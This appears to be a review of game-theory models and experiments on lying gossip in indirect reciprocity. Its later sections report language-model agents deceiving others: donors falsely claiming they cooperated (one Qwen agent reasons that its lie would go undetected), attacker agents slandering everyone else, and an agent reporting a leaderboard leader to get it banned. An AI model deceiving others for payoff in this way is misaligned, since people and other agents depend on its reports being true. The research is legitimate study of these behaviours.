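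If mistakes tend to turn bad reports into good ones, cooperation needs less gossip under all three rules studied. If they tend to turn good reports into bad ones, the result depends on the rule and the amount of noise.

| Tendency of the mistakes | Stern Judging, little noise | Stern Judging, more noise | Simple Standing or Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards good reports | Less gossip needed | Less gossip needed | Less gossip needed |
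| Slightly towards bad reports | More gossip needed | More gossip needed | More gossip needed |
| Strongly towards bad reports | More gossip needed | Less gossip needed | More gossip needed |

The table compares each bias with the same amount of unbiased noise. In a group of 100, "little noise" means that the chances of the two mistakes add up to 0.5% per exchange, and "more noise" means 2% or 3.5%.

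Strong negative bias can help cooperation under Stern Judging because it makes people agree about reputations. If nearly everyone believes that Ben is bad, observers who see a donor refuse him will judge that donor good. At the higher noise levels, a strong bias in either direction can make cooperation easier to sustain than error-free gossip does.

This doesn't mean that slander is good for a community. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested whether people who help selectively can resist defectors, and such people may succeed while wrongly refusing many who deserve help. Everyone in the model also has the same bias and applies it to every target. If a rival slandered Ben while others praised him, this would create disagreement, which makes cooperation fail in this model. The researchers suggest studying people who speak well of their own group and badly of others.

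### Error rates that can't respond to incentives

Most of the models above represent both lies and errors by a fixed probability. *Exact conditions* notes that people who refuse to help have a natural incentive to misrepresent what they did, but still gives such deception a constant rate. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026), observers also assign the wrong reputation with a fixed probability.

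Assuming a fixed rate of false reports is reasonable for errors, but for lies it leaves out the reporter's reasons. Suppose the benefit of helping is three times the cost. If 20% of reports are reversed, a person who helps has a net gain of 0.8 times the cost. If a new prize for beating rivals raises that share to 43%, she has a net loss of 0.58 times the cost. The formula is correct at each rate, but it doesn't show that the prize will raise the rate.

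Treating false reports as random errors can also lead to wrong conclusions about what makes cooperation safer. A larger benefit from being helped makes a good reputation more valuable, which may give rivals more reason to destroy it. A model with a fixed error rate leaves out this effect, so a larger benefit always makes helping more worthwhile in the model. Suppose the benefit rises from 3 to 5 times the cost of helping, and the share of reversed reports rises from 20% to 41% as a result. The expected reward for helping then falls from 1.8 to 0.9 times the cost, so helping becomes a net loss.

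## Indirect reciprocity when lying is a strategy

To predict how a prize will affect the number of false reports, a model must include what reporters gain from them. Wu and colleagues do this with fitness interdependence, a measure of how much one individual's survival and reproduction depend on another's. They use earnings in a game to stand in for survival and reproduction, so interdependence becomes the reporter's stake in what other people earn.

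If Ana has a stake of 0.5 in Ben, she gains half a token whenever he gains one. If her stake is −0.5, she loses half a token, and if it is zero, his earnings don't affect her. A positive stake can make generosity profitable. If Ana's stake is above one third, she gains by paying 1 token to give Ben 3.

A relative reward creates a negative stake even between people who have nothing against each other. Suppose Ana is competing for a prize of 20 tokens, and each token Ben earns lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point. Each of his tokens then lowers her expected winnings by 0.2 tokens, so her stake in him is −0.2.

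### When the truth pays

In the model, the target either always cooperates or always defects. The reporter knows which, and tells the audience either the truth or the opposite. The audience believes her and then plays a game with the target once. The reporter doesn't take part, so she gains or loses only through her stakes in the two players. The truth is her better choice if

(stake in audience × *A*) + (stake in target × *T*) > 0

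Here *A* is how much more the audience earns after the truth than after the lie, and *T* is the same difference for the target. Either can be negative.

Wu and colleagues analyse four games, which between them cover the possible combinations of signs:

- In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together. The truth about a cooperative target helps both, because the audience joins him.
- In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck and either can clear the road. An audience that knows the target will dig leaves him to do all the work, so the truth about a cooperative target helps the audience and hurts the target.
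- The helping game is the donation game with the audience as the donor. The truth about a cooperative target costs the audience *c* and gives the target *b*.
- In the punishment game, the audience can pay to fine a defector. The truth about a defector costs both of them money.

A reporter should therefore be honest when telling the truth moves both players' earnings in the direction she wants, and lie when it moves both the wrong way. Otherwise she has to compare the sizes of the two effects. The table applies this rule to a cooperative target in the first three games and to a defector in the last.

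| Game | Positive stake in both | Positive in audience, negative in target | Negative in audience, positive in target | Negative stake in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Honest | Depends | Depends | Lie |
| Snowdrift | Depends | Honest | Lie | Depends |
| Helping | Depends | Lie | Honest | Depends |
| Punishment | Lie | Depends | Depends | Honest |

So half of the time, a reporter needs to know only who gains and who loses. Wu and colleagues also simulated reporters who misjudge the amounts. These reporters made most of their wrong choices when the truth and the lie were worth nearly the same to them, which can happen only in the cases marked "depends".

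### A rival in the audience or as the target

The same inequality applies to the trust game. Suppose Ana knows that a receiver returns half of what he gets, and her rival Carla will send him either all of her 10 tokens or nothing. If Ana tells the truth, Carla and the receiver end up with 15 tokens each. If Ana calls him untrustworthy, Carla keeps her 10 and he gets nothing. Telling the truth adds 5 tokens to Carla's earnings and 15 to the receiver's. If Ana has a stake of −0.2 in Carla and none in the receiver, telling the truth is worth −1 token to her, so she lies.

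If the receiver is Ana's friend and she has a stake of 0.1 in him, the truth costs her 1 token through Carla but brings her 1.5 through him, so she tells it. But if he returns nothing, their friendship favors lying. The truth then saves Carla 10 tokens and costs him 30, which leaves Ana 5 tokens worse off than false praise would.

Suppose that Ana competes with Ben, and Dev must decide whether to pay 1 token to give Ben 3. Ana's stake in Ben is −0.2, and she has no stake in Dev. If Ben is cooperative, telling the truth would lead Dev to help him and cost Ana 0.6 tokens, so she calls Ben a defector. If Ben is a defector, she tells the truth, because a lie would lead Dev to help him and cost her the same 0.6 tokens.

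If her rivalry with Dev were stronger, she would praise Ben honestly instead. With a stake of −0.7 in Dev, the praise would cost her 0.6 tokens through Ben but gain her 0.7 through Dev, because he pays for the help.

This result depends on the game ending there. In a community that judges donors, Dev would save 1 by refusing to help Ben, but could lose 3 later if people who know Ben is cooperative refuse to help Dev. Slandering Ben would then harm both of Ana's rivals. Wu and colleagues' model leaves out such later rounds.

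### How well the rule fits the experiments

The rule correctly predicts the main result of the Queensland trust game, in which Peters and Fonseca found that investors lied about twice as often to competitors as to others. It also correctly predicts that investors would misrepresent both good and bad receivers to a rival.

The model doesn't explain why about a fifth of messages in the control condition were false. When both stakes are zero, the truth and the lie are worth the same, so the rule predicts neither. Wu and colleagues suggest that anger is a sign of a negative stake, which might explain why investors wanted to punish receivers who had kept the money. But with only two types of target, the truth about a bad one already does as much harm as any report can, so the model doesn't explain why many angry investors exaggerated.

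The rule also fails to explain why rivals such as the envelope stuffers held back, underreporting each other's output by about a fifth when they could have reported zero. A selfish reporter sends whichever message earns more, however small the gain. Adding a personal cost of lying partly explains this restraint. If Ana would give up 2 tokens to avoid lying, she won't slander the receiver for a gain of 1, but she will if a prize three times as large raises the gain to 3. Wu and colleagues propose using their model as a baseline for testing such influences, including the norm that honesty is the best policy.

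Reporters with a financial stake don't always follow the rule either. In a study by Dores Cruz and colleagues, reporters slandered cooperative targets no more often when they could profit from it.

The assumption that audiences believe everything is also too strong. Investors in Queensland gave a competitor's report about half the weight of a teammate's. *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) found that people also believe gossip less when the gossiper competes with the target. If the audience acts on reports only half the time, Ana's lie to Carla is worth an average of 0.5 tokens instead of 1. This might deter someone who dislikes lying, but a purely selfish reporter would still lie.

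### Defectors who call themselves cooperative

The rule describes the best choice for one reporter with fixed stakes. Evolutionary models track a population in which strategies that earn more spread through reproduction or imitation.

*Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) simulates players who meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each of the 39 strategies combines a rule for playing the game with rules for starting rumours and passing them on.

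The liars in this model are defectors who tell others that they are cooperative, so their false reports are about themselves. Their main opponents, a group of strategies called ADVISOR, cooperate and start rumours about defectors. These warnings can keep liars from spreading even when the same two players seldom meet twice. But if true rumours rarely arrive and false ones travel quickly, the advisors mistake liars for cooperators, and the liars take over.

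A more careful group, CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR, survives under these conditions. Its members pass on only rumours from players who have cooperated with them. Suppose Farid defects against everyone and tells Ana that he is cooperative. If Ana were an ordinary advisor, she might repeat this to Ben, who might repeat it to Carla. If she is a conditional advisor, she doesn't repeat it, because Farid has never cooperated with her, so his lie reaches only the people he tells directly.

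Cooperators who ignored rumours and relied on their own experience lost to the liars under the same conditions. If players seldom meet twice, a defector can exploit each of them once before they know what he is like, and what they learn is then of little use.

The filter works because everyone who lies in this model also defects. It would not stop a reporter who cooperates with everyone and slanders her rivals. Ana could help Carla, Dev and Eva whenever she meets them, and they would all pass on what she says about Ben. A competitor for a promotion has good reason to do this, because helping people improves her standing and slander damages her rival's.

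### Gossip sessions between games

Motohide Seki and Mayuko Nakamaru developed a model in which reporters can also lie about others. Nobody watches the games, and players learn what happened only through gossip sessions between games. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity with Gossiping* (Seki, 2015) describes how this works when players start only honest reports, praising partners who cooperated and criticising those who defected.

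Players in the model judge each other by image scoring, so Ana's reputation suffers if she refuses to cooperate with Farid, a known defector, and he truthfully reports it. But she has cooperated with Carla and Dev, and they spread favourable reports about her. In simulations, such reports preserved cooperation for a long time, even though players had no rule for excusing justified refusals.

However, honest gossip did not stop liars. Seki reports that a liar who started false criticism of others or spread false praise of itself could earn more than the average cooperator who gossiped honestly.

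In *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (2016), Seki and Nakamaru found that frequent gossip favoured cooperation when nobody started false reports. When the population included liars or biased gossipers, a moderate number of gossip sessions worked best. A likely reason is that extra sessions spread true reports but also false ones, which even honest players repeat, and eventually the harm from the false reports outweighs the benefit of the true ones.

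Group size also affects how much gossip cooperators need. Giardini and Vilone found in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) that cooperators needed at least five stages of gossip to outcompete defectors in groups of 4, but only two in groups of 20. They conclude that agents choose partners more accurately when they exchange more information. Seki and Nakamaru's results suggest that this holds only when few people set out to deceive.

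Listeners in Seki and Nakamaru's model could either believe everyone or ignore players they considered untrustworthy. Believing everyone usually worked better. This may be because distrustful listeners also ignore many honest people. Suppose they ignore 80% of liars and 20% of honest speakers, and guess correctly half of the time when they ignore a report. The table shows how often listeners reach the right conclusion.

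| Share of speakers who lie | Believe everyone | Ignore untrustworthy speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 75% |

Distrust helps here only when more than a fifth of speakers lie. Slanderers can also exploit it. If Ana convinces people that Ben is untrustworthy, they may ignore his denial and anything true he says about her.

### Relying on personal experience

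Fukuda and Nakamaru, in *The evolution of cooperation when players privately evaluate others' reputations*, studied a wider range of lies in the donation game. One kind of defector calls good people bad and bad people good, while another calls everyone good. Both claim to be good themselves. A third kind tells the truth about everyone and admits to being bad.

Cooperators who trusted gossip more than their own experience could outperform honest defectors, but they lost when lying defectors were present. The most successful cooperators put their own experience first, judged how credible each source was, and used only the latest gossip. They could succeed in some conditions where players who relied on experience alone could not.

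These results seem to contradict Seki and Nakamaru's finding that it is usually better to believe everyone. But the successful strategy does several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distrusting liars. In both this model and the 2004 one, liars also defect, so experience of playing with someone is a good guide to whether they lie.

Schmid and colleagues note that players in Nakamaru's earlier models, with Kawata and with Seki, tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable. Their own model allows a calculation of when this makes sense. Cooperation based on personal experience requires that the chance of meeting the same person again is at least *c*/*b*. If players also use information about how others were treated, and a share *e* of it is false, the required chance in a group of *n* people is

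*c* / [*b* + (*n* − 2)((1 − 2*e*)*b* − *c*)]

The formula has no solution when the expression in square brackets is zero or negative. In a group of 50 with a benefit of three times the cost, players who use only their own experience need a 33% chance of meeting again. The table gives the chance required when players also use information from others.

| Share of outside information that is false | Required chance of meeting again |
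|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 7.9% |
| 33.3% | 33% |
| 43% | Cooperation not possible |

The advantage of outside information disappears abruptly when about a third of it is false. If 43% were false, people would have to rely on their own experience, and those who rarely met the same person twice could not sustain cooperation. But Schmid and colleagues assume that people never misjudge their own experience. When they applied the same error rate to both kinds of information, there were no conditions in which only personal experience could sustain cooperation.

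### Liars who gain nothing

The most pessimistic model, in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016), separates lying from other bad behaviour. It starts from a game that Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak published in 2009. A donor can give up 1 point to give the recipient a benefit, which ranged from 1 to 5 points in the simulations. A donor can also give up 1 point to make the recipient lose 4, or do nothing. Players form their own opinions of each donor and then adopt those of randomly chosen speakers.

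In the original game, speakers were honest apart from occasional mistakes. Számadó and colleagues added three ways of lying.

| Reporting strategy | About someone the reporter considers good | About someone the reporter considers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Good" | "Bad" |
| Always praises | "Good" | "Good" |
| Always criticises | "Bad" | "Bad" |
| Reverses the truth | "Bad" | "Good" |

Reporters could combine any of these strategies with any way of treating others, so a liar might be a generous donor. At the start, 80% of players reported honestly and 80% cooperated with people of good reputation. The researchers ran the simulation 1,700 times for each assessment rule and counted a run as a collapse if the original cooperative strategy had disappeared and cooperation had fallen below 5%. They also tried raising both starting shares to 90%, and raising the harm done by punishment from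 4 to 6. The table shows the number of runs, out of 1,700, in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

| Assessment rule | Standard start | 90% honest and cooperative | Harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Simple Standing | 96 | 107 | Not applicable |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern Judging | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Cooperation survived in about 3% of the 17,000 runs. It lasted longest under Shunning and Simple Standing, two rules that give donors the same reputation however they treat a person considered bad. (The paper's discussion at one point lists Simple Standing among the rules that collapse quickly, but in its results the rules that did so were image scoring and Stern Judging.) A larger benefit delayed the collapse under Simple Standing but made little difference under image scoring.

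Liars spread in this model even though they gain nothing from lying. How much help a player receives depends on what others say about her, and she loses nothing by sending a false report. Honest and dishonest reporters therefore do about equally well, and the number of each changes by chance. If chance made all four reporting strategies equally common, half of the original reports about good people and half of those about bad people would be false, so reports would carry no information.

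If the 20% of reporters who start out dishonest were split evenly among the three lying strategies, about 13% of original reports would be false. By the simplified threshold for random errors, cooperation could survive that many false reports with a benefit of 1.4 times the cost. But cooperation can still collapse in a population that starts well within the safe range, because nothing in the model keeps the share of liars from rising.

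More gossip doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 80 out of 100 messages about Ben say he is good, and 10% of the people who hear them pass on the opposite. Eight favourable messages become unfavourable, but only two unfavourable ones become favourable. Reversing messages therefore strengthens the less common opinion and keeps people from agreeing, whether the majority is right or wrong. Random errors are easier to eliminate because people who make occasional mistakes usually pass on what they hear correctly.

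Számadó and colleagues define deception as misleading someone to gain an advantage, but the lies in their simulations bring no advantage. The results show that cooperation can collapse even without an incentive to lie, if people are indifferent to honesty. Real people don't seem indifferent, since most messages in the Queensland control condition were accurate.

The researchers anticipated the objection that gossip increases cooperation in experiments, and replied that participants in those experiments had no reason to deceive each other. Peters and Fonseca later gave participants such a reason and found no measurable fall in trust, but 20 rounds with unsuspecting receivers could not rule out an eventual collapse.

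### What could make honesty pay

The models reach different conclusions largely because they differ in whether listeners can identify liars, and whether lying costs the liar anything.

| Model | Who lies | What listeners can use to judge reports | When cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamaru and Kawata | Defectors, about themselves | Other rumours, and whether the source has cooperated | When true rumours arrive often enough, or players filter their sources |
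| Seki and Nakamaru | Liars and biased gossipers | How trustworthy the source seems | Best chance with a moderate amount of gossip |
| Fukuda and Nakamaru | Defectors, about themselves and others | Own experience and the source's credibility | When experience comes first and players choose sources carefully |
| Számadó and colleagues | Anyone, about others | Nothing | Rarely |

Számadó and colleagues stress that Nakamaru and Kawata's players could check rumours against other information. When players interacted too rarely to check them, liars became more common. In a large population where people meet at most once, hardly anyone can follow enough interactions to find out who lies.

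A community could also give people reputations as reporters and refuse to help those who lie. Suppose Ana gains 2 from slandering Ben, but if people find out, they refuse to help her the next five times she needs it. If help is worth 3 each time, she loses 15. Lying leaves her worse off on average if the chance of detection is above about 13%. If a prize raises her gain to 6, that threshold rises to 40%.

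False criticism may be hard to detect this often, because an audience that believes it avoids the target and so has little chance to learn that it is false. Comparing several reports can help, but someone must still decide which are true. If Ben says that Ana lied, he too may be lying. Számadó and colleagues call this the problem of second-order honesty, since checking one report produces another report to check. Punishing exposed liars also lets competitors harm honest rivals by falsely accusing them of lying.

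Another possible safeguard is a close relationship between the reporter and the audience. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers both cross-checking and social bonding. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a bond gives the reporter a positive stake in the audience. If Ana has a stake of −0.2 in Ben and slander would lower his earnings by 3, she gains 0.6 from it. If the slander would also lower the earnings of a friend in the audience by 2, a stake of more than 0.3 in that friend is enough to keep her honest.

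Rewarding people for sharing information doesn't necessarily make them honest. Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* summarises simulations by Pan, Hsiao and colleagues in which gossipers benefit because others cooperate with them to protect their own reputations. This can explain why people gossip even though it takes time and effort. But people may be just as careful around a gossiper they fear will slander them. Honest people can also bear the cost of building reputations. Számadó and colleagues cite a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which cooperation collapsed even when that cost was small.

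### Selection compared with a prize

None of these evolutionary models includes a separate reward for reporters who outperform others. A strategy still spreads when it earns more than the alternatives, but this usually creates a much weaker incentive to harm one rival than a prize for first place would.

Suppose ten players earn 20 tokens each, and Ana tells a lie that costs Ben 3 tokens without earning her anything. The average for the other nine falls to 19.67, which puts Ana 0.33 tokens ahead of it. In a population of 1,000, the same lie would put her only 0.003 tokens ahead. If Ana and Ben were instead tied for the lead in a contest with a 100-token prize, the lie would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 100%, making it worth 50 tokens.

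A liar's small advantage under selection grows if she slanders many people. This may partly explain why liars in Seki's simulations earned more than the average honest cooperator, since false criticism lowers that average. Players in Számadó and colleagues' model also never report on themselves, so someone who always criticises damages every reputation except her own. Her advantage must have been very small, because the mix of reporting strategies at the end of the simulations looked random.

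Wu and colleagues' model can represent a prize as a negative stake, but the stake is fixed, whereas in a real contest it changes with the standings. Ana has a strong reason to slander Ben when they are nearly tied, and hardly any when she is far ahead of him or has no chance of winning. An evolutionary model of a promotion contest would need a prize that depends on rank. False criticism of close competitors should then spread because it helps the reporter win, and false praise of them should become rare.

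## Language-model agents that report on each other's cooperation

In the evolutionary models, liars could follow only the strategies that modellers had written for them, such as always criticising. With agents built on language models, experimenters describe the game and the goal in ordinary language, and each agent decides what to say about the others and gives its reasons. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Shuhui Zhu and colleagues used such agents to test whether gossip can sustain cooperation among strangers. They call their framework ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

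### How the agents gossip

In each round of the main experiment, two agents play the donation game. The donor either gives up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5, or refuses. Only these two know what the donor did. The recipient then broadcasts a message about it, which stays in a public log that every agent can read. The same two agents never meet again, and each agent alternates between giving and receiving.

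Zhu and colleagues call the donor the actor and the recipient the witness. The donor is the target, the witness is the reporter, and the other agents are the audience. The witness is not neutral, because the donor has just helped or refused to help it.

Before writing, the witness chooses one of five tones:

- Praising expresses gratitude and approval.
- Neutral gives a matter-of-fact account.
- Mocking uses sarcasm.
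- Complaint conveys mild disappointment.
- Criticism is a harsh negative judgement.

She then writes a message of up to 150 words. The instructions ask for a message about the donor's action but don't tell her to be truthful.

The instructions tell every agent to be "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and to care only about its own expected payoff. Before answering, each agent must consider whether a different choice would earn it more in total. In the main experiment, the instructions also explain how to look for an equilibrium.

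### When gossip can support cooperation

If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish donor refuses to give in that round because a good reputation can no longer help them. Donors in the round before then have no reason to protect their reputations, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Refusal is also the only equilibrium in an endless game if only the recipient ever learns what a donor did.

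Gossip can change this in an endless game if agents care enough about the future. The discount factor, written here as δ (delta), is the value today of one unit received a turn later. A donor who helps loses *c* now and, if her good name brings her help on her next turn, gains a benefit worth δ*b* today. Helping pays when

δ*b* ≥ *c*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, δ must be at least 0.2. The main experiment used 0.99.

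Zhu and colleagues show that universal refusal to help remains an equilibrium however high δ is, because donors gain nothing from a good reputation if every other donor ignores the gossip. Cooperation also collapses if all witnesses send false messages. The theory therefore shows that selfish agents could cooperate, but it does not establish whether language models will.

### Why the witness has no reason to prefer the truth

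The proof describes a community in which witnesses tell the truth and donors help anyone whom no witness has ever reported for refusing. Ana's report about Ben affects how others treat Ben but not how they treat Ana, because they look only at what witnesses have said about her, and she will never meet Ben again. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that she cannot gain by lying, but she also cannot lose by it.

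The published proof has a gap elsewhere, which also weakens image scoring. If Ana refuses to help Farid, who has a bad record, his truthful report of her refusal ruins her own record, so her threat to refuse him isn't credible.

The conclusion also holds if donors judge refusals by Simple Standing instead. Ana can then refuse Farid safely, and helping a recipient with a good reputation is still worthwhile when δ is at least *c*/*b*. Her own earnings don't depend on what she reports, so telling the truth is one of several equally good replies.

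Even a small reward for damaging Ben's reputation would therefore make a selfish witness lie. If Ana gained a hundredth of a unit for every unit Ben lost, a false report that deprived him of one benefit would earn her 0.05 units, and nothing in the equilibrium would offset that gain. Once all witnesses reason this way, their reports carry no information and donors have no reason to help.

A prize for first place doesn't always have this effect. Suppose nine agents each give four times and receive four times. If everyone cooperates, each ends with 16 units. Now suppose Ana falsely reports that Ben refused to help her, and Dev, the next donor Ben meets, refuses him. Ben ends with 11 units and Ana still ends with 16, but Dev keeps the unit that helping Ben would have used and ends with 17.

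| What Ana's bonus depends on | Without the lie | With the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing ahead of Ben | They tie | She wins |
| Her lead over the others' average | 0 units | 0.5 units |
| Finishing first, with ties broken at random | 1 chance in 9 | No chance, because Dev wins |

The lie would help Ana win the first prize if Ben were her only close rival and Dev were far behind. But when all the agents are level, the lie makes a third agent the winner. An experimenter who offered only a first prize might therefore find little slander and wrongly conclude that relative rewards don't encourage it.

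### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with nine agents in each run. The experimenters told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds, when every pair had met once. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs per model.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
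| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, and for the first five the effect is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance. The averages for Qwen and Gemini are much less certain because their standard errors exceed 20 percentage points. With only five runs, errors that large mean that donors helped nearly always in some runs and seldom in others. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

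The stronger reasoning models responded to the value of the future much as the theory predicts. DeepSeek's reasoning mode helped every time when δ was 0.99, 80% of the time when it was 0.5, and never when it was 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2. GPT-4o Mini helped every time even at 0.1, where helping was a losing strategy for a selfish agent. If the rules rewarded slander, a model that follows its incentives as closely as DeepSeek's did might slander a rival, while one that cooperates regardless of incentives might still report honestly. Zhu and colleagues did not reward agents for outranking each other, so these are guesses.

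The agents' explanations suggest another reason for honest reports. In one variant, witnesses could send only a 1 for approval or a 0 as a warning. An o4-mini agent that had received help reasoned that a false 0 "risks undermining the system of mutual cooperation" and would lower its own earnings in the long run. In the formal equilibrium, a single lie would not lower the witness's payoff, so the agent expected a benefit from honesty that isn't in the proof. Such a belief could deter slander even when an agent gains a little from it. But the instructions asked agents for strategic reasoning, and the explanations they wrote may not be what produced their choices.

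The agents also relied on knowing what a report meant. When 1 and 0 had no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation rate was 20%. It rose to 99% when the instructions defined 1 as positive and 0 as negative. Four other models cooperated less with these agreed signals than with written messages, which suggests that a report's wording can matter as well as its verdict.

A simulated market gave similar results in a setting closer to online reviews. Six sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers reviewed them publicly. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, sellers chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. But only buyers could write reviews, and they had nothing to gain by misleading other buyers. A seller who could post as a buyer would have a motive to write false reviews of competitors, as a hotel owner does when a competitor is next door.

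### False reports without a motive

Some witnesses sent false reports although they gained nothing by it. After a donor called Jack refused to help, a Gemini agent praised him and announced that he had cooperated. In another case, Jack did help, but a Qwen agent condemned him for defecting and advised others not to help him.

These count as misreports under the definition used for human reporters only if the agent knew what Jack had done. The experimenters had told it, but a language model can garble information in its instructions. The Qwen agent described its false accusation as a duty to provide reliable feedback, which looks more like an error than a plan to harm Jack. Zhu and colleagues give these messages as examples and don't say how common such reports were, so nobody can tell how many of the false reports in a competitive version would be due to competition.

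Tone is also a poor guide to honesty. Witnesses mostly praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, the reasoning models usually criticised the donor, while the chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. A neutral comment can be true, and harsh criticism of a donor who refused is true in substance even if it exaggerates.

### Two agents that defame the rest

To test resistance to deliberate slander, Zhu and colleagues added two attackers who always refused to help, falsely praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The researchers explain that capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience, discounted the invented criticism and became less willing to help the attackers.

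Earning more than the attackers is a fairly easy standard to meet. In a fully cooperative group, an agent earns an average of 2 units per round, since it gains 5 in half of its rounds and loses 1 by helping in the other half. An attacker never helps, so it earns 2.5 units per round if everyone helps it. If the ordinary agents kept earning 2, the attacker would earn less than they do once others refused it more than one time in five. Even then, its false reports might have substantially reduced the honest agents' earnings. Measuring that loss requires comparing their earnings with those in a group where the same two agents refuse to help but send no false reports.

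The attackers were also easy to recognise because they refused everyone they met, which gave those agents good reason to doubt the attackers' reports about others. A competitor who helped everyone and slandered only her closest rival would give other agents no such reason for doubt. The test therefore shows some resistance to free riders who lie, but provides little evidence about cooperative agents who lie to get ahead.

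### Which models lied about themselves

In another version, recipients still reported on donors, but donors could also announce what they had done, truthfully or not. The next table shows how often donors helped and how often they described their own action truthfully. The last column shows the share of refusals that donors misreported, calculated from these two figures on the assumption that donors who helped always said so.

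| Model | Donors who helped | Truthful self-reports | Refusals misreported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% | Nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 36% | 64% |
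| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | All |

A model can have a high rate of truthful reports simply because it rarely refused to help. GPT-4o Mini reported truthfully in 91% of rounds, but apparently lied nearly every time it had refused. Gemini refused more often and admitted refusing more often. With only five runs per model, small differences between these estimates are unreliable.

A Qwen agent's explanation shows that it lied deliberately. The agent refused to help in the first round but announced that it had cooperated. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but reasoned that other agents would not know whom to believe because neither it nor the recipient had a track record.

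Zhu and colleagues call this strategy short-sighted because the models that used it most earned little. But each run appears to have used a single model for all nine agents, so Qwen's earnings of zero, which came from a group where everyone refused, don't show what one liar would earn among honest agents. The option to self-report may itself have damaged trust, since LLaMA's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 15% when it was available, and Kimi's fell from 73% to 22%.

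These lies are about the speaker's own conduct, as in Nakamaru and Kawata's model. They show that some language models, when told to maximise their own payoff, will deceive an audience without being told to lie. Slandering another agent might be easier or harder for them. For example, a model trained to be polite could be more willing to praise itself than to accuse another agent.

### How RepuNet's agents judge gossip

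In ALIGN, every witness reports to everyone, and each agent decides how much to believe. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system that gives agents more choice about gossiping and a fixed procedure for judging what they hear.

After an interaction, a RepuNet agent decides whether to gossip about its partner. If so, it chooses a listener from the agents it is connected to. The listener summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible". The instructions tell the listener to consider the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener rated as not credible. The listener then updates its opinion of the gossip's target and, if the two are already connected, decides whether to keep the connection.

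Neither criterion compares the message with what the target did. Suppose Ana helps everyone but falsely tells Carla that Ben cheated her. Carla thinks well of Ana and has believed most of the gossip she has heard, so she has two reasons to believe this report. Her record of earlier gossip consists of her own past ratings, so having believed ten false reports would make her more willing to believe an eleventh.

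Ren and colleagues ran the system with 20 agents based on GPT-4o Mini. Their descriptions made half of the agents self-interested and half altruistic. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
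|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made almost no difference because agents could still judge each other from their own encounters and choose partners accordingly. Accurate gossip therefore had little opportunity to help, and false gossip would probably have had little opportunity to do harm. ALIGN is a harder test of reporting because its agents never meet the same partner twice and can judge partners only by other agents' reports.

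About 90% of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with people's preference for negative gossip. They measured this with software that classifies the sentiment of a text, so the figure doesn't measure how many messages were true. The high share may partly reflect good behaviour, because 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end. The altruistic agents may also have been inclined to speak kindly of others. As in ALIGN, no agent received a reward for finishing ahead of another.

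### Leaderboards, markets and scarce places

A few recent simulations come closer to competition between reporter and target. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes an environment in which agents can report one another for breaking norms, and uses a written coding scheme to find agents that misuse this power against rivals. One of its examples is an agent that tries to move up the leaderboard by reporting the leader to get it banned.

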